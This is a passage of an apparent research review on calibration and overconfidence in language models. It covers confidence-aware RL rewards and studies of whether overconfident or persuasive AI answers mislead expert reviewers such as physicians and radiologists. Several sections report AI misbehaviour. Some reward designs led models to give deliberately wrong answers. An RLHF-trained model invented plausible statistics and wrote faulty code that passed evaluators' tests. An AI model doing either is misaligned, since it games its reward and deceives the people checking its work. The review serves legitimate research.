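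In a smaller test with summed scores, the best temperatures were between 2.2 and 4.6 for the general model and between 1.3 and 1.7 for BioMistral. Averaging may therefore correct the general model's overconfidence while making BioMistral underconfident. Rasmussen and Qin offer this as a possible explanation but did not test it directly. Fitting a separate temperature to each model removed most of the difference under summed scoring, and both models then had an average ECE of about 0.08.

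### Differences in training stages

Specialisation can mean continued pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, preference training or reinforcement learning, and these may affect confidence differently. For instance, another round of preference training could make a medical assistant more overconfident even if the answers used in that round had nothing to do with medicine.

Continued pretraining may undo some of the overconfidence an assistant gained in earlier post-training, because it returns the assistant to predicting ordinary text, a task whose loss rewards accurate probabilities. This could explain why BioMistral was slightly better calibrated than the model it was trained from in most languages. If so, continued pretraining on history books might have improved calibration as much as medical articles did. None of the comparisons between released models tests this, because none includes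 a version of the same assistant with an equal amount of extra training on general text.

### An experiment that would isolate specialisation

Researchers could separate these effects by training four models from the same assistant.

| Further training | Without preference training | With preference training |
|---|---|---|
| General text | A | B |
| Medical text | C | D |

All four models would train on the same amount of text, in similar formats, for the same number of passes. The two preference-trained models would also train on the same set of preferences. Comparing C with A would show how medical text affects calibration, and comparing D with B would show whether that effect persists after preference training. Researchers would need to repeat each training run several times, since two runs on the same data can produce different calibration.

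The tests should include medical questions that resemble the training text, medical questions that do not, and non-medical questions. If medical training raises overconfidence equally on all three, the cause is probably not specialisation in medicine. If it raises overconfidence only on the unfamiliar medical questions, the model may have become too confident about a field it only partly knows.

Researchers should give every model the same prompts, score them all the same way, and measure both answer probability and stated confidence. They should report accuracy, ECE, the Brier score and AUROC, then compare the models again on sets of answers matched for accuracy. Fitting a separate temperature for each model would show whether any remaining difference is only one of scale.

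The same design would work for legal or financial models. It is expensive for large models, and Keng and Sun's failed attempt shows that it can be hard even for a model with 8 billion parameters. Developers of specialist models could do much of it more cheaply by releasing the exact parent model, every intermediate version, and one control model trained on general text.

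## Whether training for correct answers has to cost calibration

Preference training can raise confidence because reward models often give higher scores to answers that sound sure. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards avoids that bias because it uses no reward model, but models can still become overconfident under it. It is therefore a good way to test whether accuracy and calibration conflict or whether the problem is that the usual reward doesn't depend on confidence.

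### A reward that ignores doubt

In the basic version of this training, a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, its expected reward is 0.6 whether the model states its confidence as 60% or 100%. "I don't know" gets 0, so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected reward.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make the same argument about tests in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses whenever it is unsure ranks above an otherwise identical one that admits doubt. The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit. Kalai and colleagues conclude that adding a few tests for false statements won't help much while the main benchmarks reward guessing. *Nature* published a version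 of the paper in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in each question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is above t. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs 3 points (the paper gives 2, which corresponds to a threshold of two thirds). A guess with a 70% chance of being right loses 0.2 points on average, so "I don't know" is the better reply.

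This argument explains guessing better than it explains overconfidence. A model could guess on every question and still report 5% confidence when its chance of being right is 5%, and doing so would not change its score on the usual tests.

One of the paper's theorems shows that a base model must be miscalibrated if it makes no errors on facts it had no way to learn. Calibration in this theorem means that the model's probabilities match the distribution of its training text. Replying "I don't know" about every unfamiliar birthday can break that match, even if the model's confidence in the answers it does give is accurate.

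### What happens to confidence during training

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B with the correctness reward on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two passages. They removed one or both passages from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed.

After training, accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, and the ECE of stated confidence fell from 0.53 to 0.37. But the trained model's error rate was also 0.37, and its AUROC was 0.50. It would have the same ECE and AUROC if it stated 100% confidence every time. On six sets of questions unlike those in training, accuracy hardly changed (53.3% before, 53.9% after), while ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46, again equal to the error rate. Since accuracy was nearly flat, the rise in ECE must come from higher stated confidence.

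The reward did not depend on stated confidence, so it explains why training did not correct the move to 100%, but not why the move happened. The trained model's outputs still contained usable information about its errors. The average probability of the words in its answers had an AUROC of 0.72, and a separate classifier that the researchers trained to judge the answers had an ECE of 0.07.

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained the assistant Qwen3-8B on mathematics with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Mean confidence on problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school competition, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The paper's measure of overconfidence, which is ECE counted only over bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose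 from 0.312 to 0.362. These values match the paper's averages over five mathematics tests when confidence is measured by answer probability. The table shows them beside the averages for stated confidence.

| Measure | Answer probability, before | Answer probability, after | Stated confidence, before | Stated confidence, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.0% | 60.4% | 46.4% | 57.4% |
| ECE | 0.311 | 0.248 | 0.435 | 0.372 |
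| Overconfidence measure | 0.312 | 0.362 | 0.426 | 0.363 |
| AUROC | 0.796 | 0.749 | 0.609 | 0.532 |

As accuracy improved, ECE fell for both answer probability and stated confidence, while the overconfidence measure rose for answer probability and fell for stated confidence. By definition, the overconfidence measure cannot exceed ECE, but after training it is 0.362 and ECE is 0.248. Ma and colleagues may have divided by the number of answers in the overconfident bins instead of by all answers. If so, the increase shows a wider gap between confidence and accuracy among those answers, but not necessarily more overconfidence overall. AUROC fell for both kinds of confidence, so the loss of discrimination is a more consistent finding than the rise in overconfidence.

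Other comparisons are mixed. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested models on factual questions. Qwen2.5 14B left 1,136 questions unanswered and had an ECE of 0.598. A version with supervised fine-tuning on worked reasoning left only 102 unanswered, and its ECE was higher, at 0.692. A version trained with reinforcement learning gave similar results (103 and 0.684). Since supervised fine-tuning produced both changes, neither requires a correctness reward.

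DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning, had a lower ECE than DeepSeek-V3 (0.317 against 0.496). Its accuracy was only 7 points higher, which is too little to explain the difference, so it probably also stated lower confidence on average. Tu and colleagues conclude that the side effects of this training are not inevitable and can also arise without it.

### Two arguments that the loss is inherent

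Ma and colleagues offer a proof that the correctness reward leads to certainty. For a given question, the expected reward is the total probability of the responses that earn a reward of 1. This total is linear in the probabilities, so it reaches its maximum at a corner of the set of possible distributions, where one response has a probability of 100%. They conclude that, without a term that rewards variety, the ideal model puts all its probability on a single correct response.

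That conclusion is too strong, because the reward permits a collapse onto one correct response but doesn't require it. A model that splits its probability evenly between two correct responses also earns 1, and according to the longer proof in the paper's appendix, any distribution over correct responses is equally good. Certainty harms calibration only if it carries over to questions the model gets wrong. Ma and colleagues expect this to happen because a small change to a question barely moves the model's probabilities but can change the right answer. This is plausible, but the proof doesn't show how often it happens.

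The correctness reward favors giving the most likely answer even when the model is unsure. This is an effect of the reward, not of reinforcement learning itself. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes a different reward, equal to the outcome (1 or 0) minus the probability of the option the model picked.

Suppose answer A is right 70% of the time and answer B 30%, and the model picks A 90% of the time. Under the usual reward, A earns 0.7 on average and B earns 0.3, so training keeps moving probability to A. The adjusted reward subtracts the model's probability of picking each answer, so A earns 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 on average and B earns 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. Training then moves probability back to B until the model picks A 70% of the time. On average, these updates follow the gradient of the Brier score.

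Ma and colleagues also argue that the gradients for accuracy and calibration conflict. They assume that the model is overconfident on a question, with average confidence above its accuracy, and that its right responses tend to have higher confidence than its wrong ones. Moving probability towards right responses then also raises average confidence. Because an overconfident model needs lower confidence, they argue, a step that improves accuracy works against calibration.

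However, the proof holds accuracy fixed when it computes the calibration gradient, so it leaves out how higher accuracy narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy. Suppose a model is right half the time, with 90% confidence in its right responses and 80% in its wrong ones. Its average confidence is 85%, which is 35 points too high. If training raises accuracy to 60% by moving probability from wrong responses to right ones, average confidence rises to 86% and the gap shrinks to 26 points.

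The same happens with other numbers. Each point of accuracy gained this way adds less than a point of average confidence, unless the model already gives 100% to every right response and 0% to every wrong one. Raising accuracy conflicts with lowering average confidence, but lowering confidence is only one way to close the gap between average confidence and accuracy. The conflict disappears if the loss is the square of that gap and its gradient includes the change in accuracy.

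### Paying for accurate confidence

Damani and colleagues changed the reward to include the confidence q that the model states:

R = y − (q − y)²,

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Take an answer with a 70% chance of being right. If the model states 70%, it earns 0.91 when right and −0.49 when wrong, for an average of 0.49. If it states 100%, it earns 1 or −1, for an average of 0.40. For any chance p of being right, the expected reward is

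p² − (q − p)².

The model's expected reward is highest when its stated confidence q equals p, the probability that its answer is correct. The expected reward is then p², or 0.64 for an answer with an 80% chance of being correct. Because p² increases with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct, so the best policy is both accurate and calibrated.

On HotpotQA, the model trained with this combined reward had an ECE of 0.03 and an accuracy of 62.1%, compared with 0.37 and 63.0% for the model trained with the correctness reward. On the six unfamiliar sets, the combined-reward model had an ECE of 0.21 and an accuracy of 56.2%. Prompting the correctness-trained model to analyze its uncertainty reduced its HotpotQA ECE only to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

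*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) connects this reward to the thresholds that Kalai and colleagues propose. Suppose the model answers only when its stated confidence q exceeds a threshold t, and its score is averaged over many thresholds. The paper proves that the model can't raise this average by misstating its confidence or by answering wrongly on purpose. If each threshold is weighted by 2(1 − t), so that low thresholds count more, a right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q², as in the combined reward.

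### When wrong answers pay

The balance between the two terms matters. If the reward were only −(q − y)², a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence would score 0, the highest possible, while a calibrated answer at 70% confidence would average −0.21. When Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 3B with this reward, the model's accuracy fell to almost zero on all four datasets.

If the reward keeps the correctness term but doubles the weight of the squared error, a deliberate error scores better than an honest attempt only on hard questions. When the model's stated confidence equals its chance p of being right, its expected reward is p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below 50%. An answer with a 40% chance of being right has an expected reward of −0.08, so the model does better by replying "Unknown" with 0% confidence, which scores 0. With a logarithmic penalty instead of the squared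 one, deliberate errors score better when p is below about 65%. The table shows accuracy after training with five rewards. The "Log hybrid" reward is q for a right answer and q + log(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the stated confidence.

| Reward | Chance below which errors pay | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy | DeepMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | Never | 62.7% | 21.0% | 53.1% | 41.9% |
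| Combined reward | Never | 63.2% | 20.3% | 51.1% | 39.8% |
| Squared error doubled | 50% | 53.0% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Logarithmic penalty | 65% | 20.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Log hybrid | Never | 61.1% | 19.2% | 33.1% | 29.2% |

On HotpotQA, the two reward functions that reward errors lowered accuracy proportionally more on hard questions than on easy ones, as the theory predicts. But on BigMath, another mathematics set, doubling the squared-error term lowered accuracy by less than half a point, so models don't always learn to exploit that incentive. The log hybrid never rewards errors, yet it lowered accuracy by 20 points on the easy DeepMath questions.

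### Why accuracy can still fall

The guarantee for the combined reward applies to the best possible policy and does not cover how quickly training reaches it. At a stated confidence of q, the combined reward is 2q higher for a right answer than for a wrong one. That difference is 1.8 at 90% confidence but only 0.2 at 10%, while under the correctness reward it is always 1. The combined reward therefore provides only a weak training signal for solving hard questions when the model's confidence on them is low.

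This problem remains even when the model's stated confidence matches its chance of being right. If training raises that chance from 5% to 10%, the expected reward rises by 0.05 under the correctness reward, 0.0075 under the combined reward and about 0.004 under the log hybrid. The small increase under the log hybrid may explain its losses. GRPO partly offsets this effect by rescaling rewards within each group, but Tan and colleagues trained without that step.

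The results of Ma and colleagues are consistent with this explanation. On MATH-500, where Qwen3-8B gets about 90% right, it was almost as accurate with the combined reward as with the correctness reward. On the 2024 AIME, its accuracy was 32.8% with the combined reward and 42.5% with the correctness reward, though the test has only 30 problems. The next table compares studies of the combined reward and includes a method Ma and colleagues developed, which rewards the answer and the confidence separately. The ECE figures are for stated confidence.

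| Study and task | Accuracy, correctness only | Accuracy, combined | Accuracy, separate | ECE, correctness only | ECE, combined | ECE, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | – | 0.37 | 0.03 | – |
| Damani and colleagues, mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | – | 0.26 | 0.10 | – |
| Ma and colleagues, mathematics | 60.4% | 56.5% | 60.8% | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
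| *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, mathematics | 64.2% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.12 |

*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with three training runs per method. In mathematics, accuracy was 70.6% with the correctness reward, 68.2% with the combined reward and 72.2% with separate rewards. In coding, the figures were 58.1%, 55.3% and 57.6% respectively.

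The combined reward lowered accuracy by 2 to 4 points in two studies and by less than 1 point, or not at all, in the other two. Three of the four used Qwen3-8B and the same source of mathematics problems, so the reward alone can't explain why the results differ. The training algorithm, the prompt and the length of training also differed. In Ma and colleagues' study, just asking the correctness-trained model to state its confidence lowered its accuracy from 60.4% to 57.4%, close to the 56.5% of the model trained with the combined reward. But the model trained with separate rewards also stated its confidence and kept its accuracy.

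### Separating the rewards

Ma and colleagues have the model write its reasoning and answer first, then its confidence. The reward for a right answer changes only the probabilities of the reasoning and answer tokens, and the reward for calibration changes only those of the confidence tokens. The model therefore gains nothing by answering wrongly on purpose, and a right answer earns the full reward whatever confidence the model states. When the researchers combined the two rewards again, accuracy fell from 60.8% to 57.3% and ECE doubled to 0.258. They attribute this to the gradient conflict, but a weaker learning signal on hard questions could have the same effect.

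Their confidence reward is −|q − target|, where q is the model's stated confidence and the target is halfway between the answer's own outcome and the share of right answers in its group of eight. Tan and colleagues point out that this is not a proper scoring rule. If the model gets a question right 70% of the time and can't tell its right attempts from its wrong ones, the target is 85% for a right attempt and 35% for a wrong one. The average absolute error is smallest at the median target, so the model does best by stating 85%, which is 15 points above its actual accuracy.

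This may be why separate rewards improve accuracy more reliably than calibration. In Fan and colleagues' mathematics experiments, separate rewards gave an ECE of 0.217, compared with 0.199 for the correctness reward and 0.159 for the combined reward. Using only the group's share as the target would avoid the bias, but Ma and colleagues found that this raised ECE from 0.128 to 0.209.

Training with a proper reward can still produce a miscalibrated model if the algorithm distorts the reward. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) trained models to predict the probability of random yes/no events, with a reward based on log loss. Two other algorithms produced calibrated models, but GRPO produced highly overconfident ones because it divides each reward by the spread of rewards in its group.

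As a simplified example, suppose an event has an 80% chance and the model's predictions are close to 80%. When the event occurs, raising the prediction increases the reward at a rate of 1/0.8 = 1.25. When it doesn't, raising the prediction lowers the reward at a rate of 1/0.2 = 5. Weighted by how often each outcome happens, the rates are 0.8 × 1.25 = 1 and 0.2 × 5 = 1, so they cancel and the prediction stays at 80%. Dividing the rewards by their spread makes both unweighted rates equal to 1. The upward push is then 0.8 and the downward push 0.2, so training drives the prediction towards 100%.

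### Models that use only a few confidence values

A model can learn from a calibration reward only through the confidence values it states. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* reports that three models, including Qwen3-8B, gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses before training with such a reward. The paper proves that the update to each value is at most proportional to how often the model states it. If a model states 95% in 98 of every 100 responses, the other two responses provide nearly all the evidence that a different value would earn a higher reward.

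The combined reward lowered ECE in this study, but the model still used few distinct confidence values. Its accuracy was 39 points lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, while its average confidence was only about 10 points lower. The researchers therefore added a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, with equal numbers of examples for each confidence level. With the same reinforcement learning, ECE on mathematics was 0.086 with the added round and 0.145 without it, and accuracy was 67.2% and 65.3%, respectively.

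Fan and colleagues reserve two tokens, one for high confidence and one for low, instead of having the model write a percentage. They define confidence as the high-confidence token's share of the two tokens' combined probability. This value varies continuously, so they can train it directly with a squared error instead of a reward. On mathematics, their model has 372 usable cut-offs for deciding which answers to accept, compared with 15 for the model trained with the combined reward and 22 for the one trained with separate rewards.

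They also use the model's confidence to improve accuracy, by giving more weight in training to answers whose outcome differs most from it. In one training run, accuracy on mathematics was 75.3% with this weighting and 72.1% without it.

Researchers still disagree about whether to expect a trade-off between accuracy and calibration. Of two papers from October 2026, *RL-ARC* aims for better calibration "without substantially sacrificing accuracy", while *Prospective Hindsight* reports improvements in both.

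## Whether overconfident answers mislead expert reviewers

Experts often check a model's answers for errors before anyone acts on them. Overconfidence could weaken this safeguard by making wrong answers look as reliable as right ones. This requires four conditions: the model is overconfident, its wording conveys that confidence, the reviewer relies on the wording, and the reviewer's expertise does not correct for that reliance. Many assistants are overconfident, though specialised models are not consistently more so than general ones. There is less evidence on the other three conditions, and most of it comes from experiments that did not measure the model's calibration.

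Suppose a radiologist is right in 75% of cases and accepts every answer that a model gives at 90% confidence. If the model is calibrated, the radiologist's accuracy on those cases rises to 90%. If only 65% of those answers are right, it falls to 65%.

An expert can also reject answers, but even calibrated confidence is a poor guide to when to do so. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time, a radiologist is right 75% of the time, and their errors are independent. The model is right and the radiologist wrong in 0.9 × 0.25 = 22.5% of cases, and the reverse holds in 0.1 × 0.75 = 7.5%. When only one of them is right, it is the model 75% of the time, not 90%. If the model were right only 65% of the time, it would be the radiologist in 62% of such cases.

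### What readers infer from the wording

Reviewers seldom see the answer probabilities that most calibration research measures, so they have to judge from the text how far to trust an answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well a model's text conveys its confidence to readers. They recruited 301 people in the United States through an online platform. Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answer and usually an explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right.

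GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. The researchers measured the models' confidence by the probability of the option letter or, for trivia, by P(True). In the first experiment, 122 participants read the models' default explanations. The table compares how well the models' confidence and the participants' estimates separated right answers from wrong ones.

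| Model and questions | AUROC, model's confidence | AUROC, readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The models' probabilities held useful information about which answers were right, but little of it reached the readers. Readers' estimates also had a much higher ECE than the models' confidence. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because readers overestimated the models' accuracy. The choice of questions probably exaggerated this overestimate. The researchers picked questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time, and readers used to a higher success rate would look overconfident. The gap in AUROC is stronger evidence because it doesn't have this problem.

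In the second experiment, the researchers instructed the models to write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", whatever their actual confidence. Each phrase appeared with a long explanation, a short one or none. Readers' estimates rose with the certainty of the wording for all three models. They also rose with the length of the explanation, although long explanations did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Average AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for a bare statement such as "I am not sure the answer is [B]".

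Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the estimates for which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. In this subset, participants' calibration and discrimination were better than with the default explanations, but their answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose another, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right 39% of the time. Knowing that an answer was doubtful could not help them much because they had no better one. Experts often would have a better answer, so accurate wording might help them more, but this study did not test experts.

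These results show that wording affects trust, and that the confidence it conveys can differ greatly from the model's internal confidence. A model with calibrated answer probabilities can still mislead readers if it explains every answer in the same assured tone, and overconfident probabilities won't mislead them if the model writes cautiously. Calibration scores based on option letters are therefore a poor guide to whether a model's text will mislead a reviewer.

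### Preference training and persuasive errors

Reward models tend to score confident wording higher, so preference training might make wrong answers harder to spot. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by having people judge answers from a model before and after RLHF.

For reading comprehension, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, hired through the freelance platform Upwork, were all native English speakers, and most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. They could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. For programming, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct and could run it on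 their own tests.

The researchers used two reward models for reading, one trained on people's judgements of similar question-and-answer pairs and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem, because they had seen that people check programs with a few simple tests. The last two columns of the table cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

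| Task and reward | Change in approval, percentage points | Evaluators' error rate, before | Error rate, after | Wrong answers approved, before | Wrong answers approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

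Evaluators approved more answers after RLHF, although the models were hardly more accurate. Approval of wrong answers rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading task with the specific reward model and by 18.3 points on the programming task. With the specific reward model, evaluators did worse than chance. They spent about as much time as before, so a lack of effort doesn't explain the result.

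The evaluators' comments suggest why the RLHF model misled them. On the reading task, the original model often invented irrelevant evidence or contradicted itself, while the RLHF model invented plausible statistics and argued consistently. The RLHF model's programs had fewer obvious errors and were harder to read, and faulty ones could pass every test an evaluator wrote. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the resulting model misled evaluators far less often, so the flawed reward seems to have caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

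The study by Wen and colleagues is evidence about persuasiveness more than overconfidence, because it did not measure the model's confidence, and a faulty program can mislead a reviewer even when the model expresses no confidence in it. The evaluators also weren't experts checking work in their own profession. The programming test is the closest to code review, but students with ten minutes are a weak substitute for professional reviewers who know the codebase.

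### The dispute over the set-up

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the original study's code and argued that the training set-up was unrealistic. In the reading task, the reward models scored each answer and its argument without seeing the passage, and the model being trained saw only the beginning of the passage. They had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, and it judged that about 86% to 88% didn't contain enough information to answer the question. Training under these conditions can't make the model right more often, though it can make its answers sound right.

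The critics reran the training with the general reward model. They gave both models the full passages, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original experiment had found no improvement. When they went back to the shortened passages but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy didn't fall, so the missing text explains much of the failure to learn.

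In a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique, Wen's team defends the design by saying that many companies also shorten texts during training and that real evaluators don't have time to check long documents. They stand by their claim that the misleading behaviour was unintended. The critics answer that Wen's paper never mentioned these restrictions, and that the restrictions make the effect look larger than it would be in ordinary RLHF.

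The critique weakens the claim that RLHF makes a model more convincing without making it more accurate. It doesn't show that people would spot the new model's errors, because the critics did not repeat the human evaluation. A more accurate model could still make more convincing errors. For example, if the critics' accuracy figures are combined with the approval rates that Wen and colleagues found for the general reward model, 51% of answers are wrong before RLHF and evaluators approve 46.7% of those, so 24% of all answers are wrong and approved. After RLHF, 28% of answers are wrong and evaluators approve 70.2% of those, which is 20% of all answers. Evaluators would then approve a larger share of the wrong answers, but fewer wrong answers in total.

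The critics did not retrain the programming model. They found that the set-up truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which could encourage dense code, but they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect. Their criticism therefore weakens the programming result less than the other half of the evidence, though the programming result comes from only ten evaluators.

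### Dermatologists and cited answers

The most detailed evidence on experts comes from Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They built CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and has a language model answer with citations. The test with physicians used Llama 4 Scout, a general model without further training in dermatology, so the study is about retrieval and citations rather than domain fine-tuning.

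Forty-six physicians in dermatology from 21 countries answered 16 questions each. All but three had finished their residency, and 20 had at least ten years of experience after it. They first answered each question alone. They then saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as the physicians changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones.

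Both the benefit and the harm depended on whether a physician thought at least one citation supported CORA's answer. The table covers the questions that either the physician or CORA, but not both, got right at first.

| Starting position | Good outcome | A citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right | Physician adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
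| Physician right, CORA wrong | Physician kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When CORA was wrong but a citation seemed to support it, physicians gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. This looks like the failure that critics of human oversight fear, because these specialists had already reached the correct answer and had the sources in front of them.

But the physicians would have done better on average if they had trusted CORA more. From the counts in the table, CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), while the physicians with its help were right in 82.6%. In the disputed cases where no citation seemed supportive, CORA was right in 50 and the physician's own answer was right in 25. The physicians mostly kept their own answers and ended up right in 40 of these 75 cases, compared with 50 if they had always accepted CORA's.

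Keeping only 8 of 23 right answers does not by itself show poor judgement. In disputed cases where a citation seemed supportive, CORA was right 121 times and the physician 23 times. Someone with no other information should have followed CORA every time, and would have been misled in all 23 cases where the physician was right. Chanda and colleagues write that well-calibrated reliance would bring both success rates towards 100%, but this is possible only if the physician can tell which answers are wrong.

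The case for trusting CORA depends on its accuracy, which may be lower in practice. The questions came from public test sets that the language model may have seen in training. On open-ended questions about case reports published after its training, CORA with Llama 4 was right 62% of the time. If physicians trusted it as much on such questions, they would follow more wrong answers.

The physicians' doubts may also have partly shaped how they judged the citations. Someone already leaning towards CORA's answer might read a source more generously, even though the researchers asked for the two judgements to be made separately. Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive and unsupportive citations at random, and no group saw the answers without citations. The study therefore shows that apparent support was associated with reliance, but not how much the citations affected reliance. It also doesn't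 test calibration, since the physicians saw no confidence figures and the researchers didn't vary how sure the answers sounded.

### Whether experience protects

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. The bias predates language models, and some of the best evidence on how experience affects it comes from other kinds of medical software.

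In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast finding looks, and gave them a suggested rating for each. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI system, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly.

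| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The magazine Diagnostic Imaging notes that the study did not include readings without AI. Without that baseline, the drop may overstate the harm from wrong suggestions, because right suggestions may have raised the scores in the first column. The suggestions were also wrong 30% of the time, far more often than those of systems in clinical use.

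Other studies find the same partial protection. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents, more training greatly reduced automation bias, with an odds ratio of 0.09. The study is small, and the residents read descriptions of images rather than the images. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites research in which junior trainees and non-specialists agreed with wrong AI output more often than their seniors did. It also cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong advice made participants less accurate than they were with no advice, a comparison the mammography study lacks.

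An AI system can also mislead reviewers by giving no warning. Sánchez describes a study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The readers seem to have taken the lack of a warning to mean that no cancer was present, though the sample was small and contained unusually many AI errors. Giving no warning also conveys confidence, and changing the wording of the system's output would not correct this.

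Some of this is ordinary trust in advice, whether it comes from a machine or a person. In another experiment that Sánchez reports, physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by similar amounts in both cases.

Regular use of AI might also erode the expertise that gives reviewers some protection. After four Polish endoscopy centres introduced AI, the share of unassisted colonoscopies that found growths called adenomas fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Sánchez treats this as an early signal, because the study compared two three-month periods without randomisation, and the patients or other conditions may have changed between them.

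### Training physicians to be sceptical

Teaching experts about AI errors might keep them from being misled, even though experience does not. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six written cases and could consult a language model's recommendations. The researchers planted clinically significant errors in one group's recommendations for three of the cases, and none in the other group's.

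The physicians who received the erroneous recommendations reasoned less accurately. Their average score was 14 percentage points below the 84.9% of the group with error-free advice, according to the newsletter AI-Rx. If that average covers all six cases and the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, the loss on those three was about 28 points. The newsletter attributes the harm to using AI at all, but both groups had a language model, so the difference comes from the planted errors.

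These physicians could still be misled after taking the course. The trial can't show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. It also didn't vary how confident the recommendations sounded.

Physicians can also trust a model too little. In a trial by Goh and colleagues that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked on complex cases with or without access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with access and 74% without, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers did not measure why the physicians failed to benefit, but they may have dismissed good advice. Making a model sound less sure would reduce overreliance in some cases but lead physicians to ignore useful advice in others, so putting the same warning on every answer isn't a substitute for calibrated confidence.

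### Explanations, reasoning and lists

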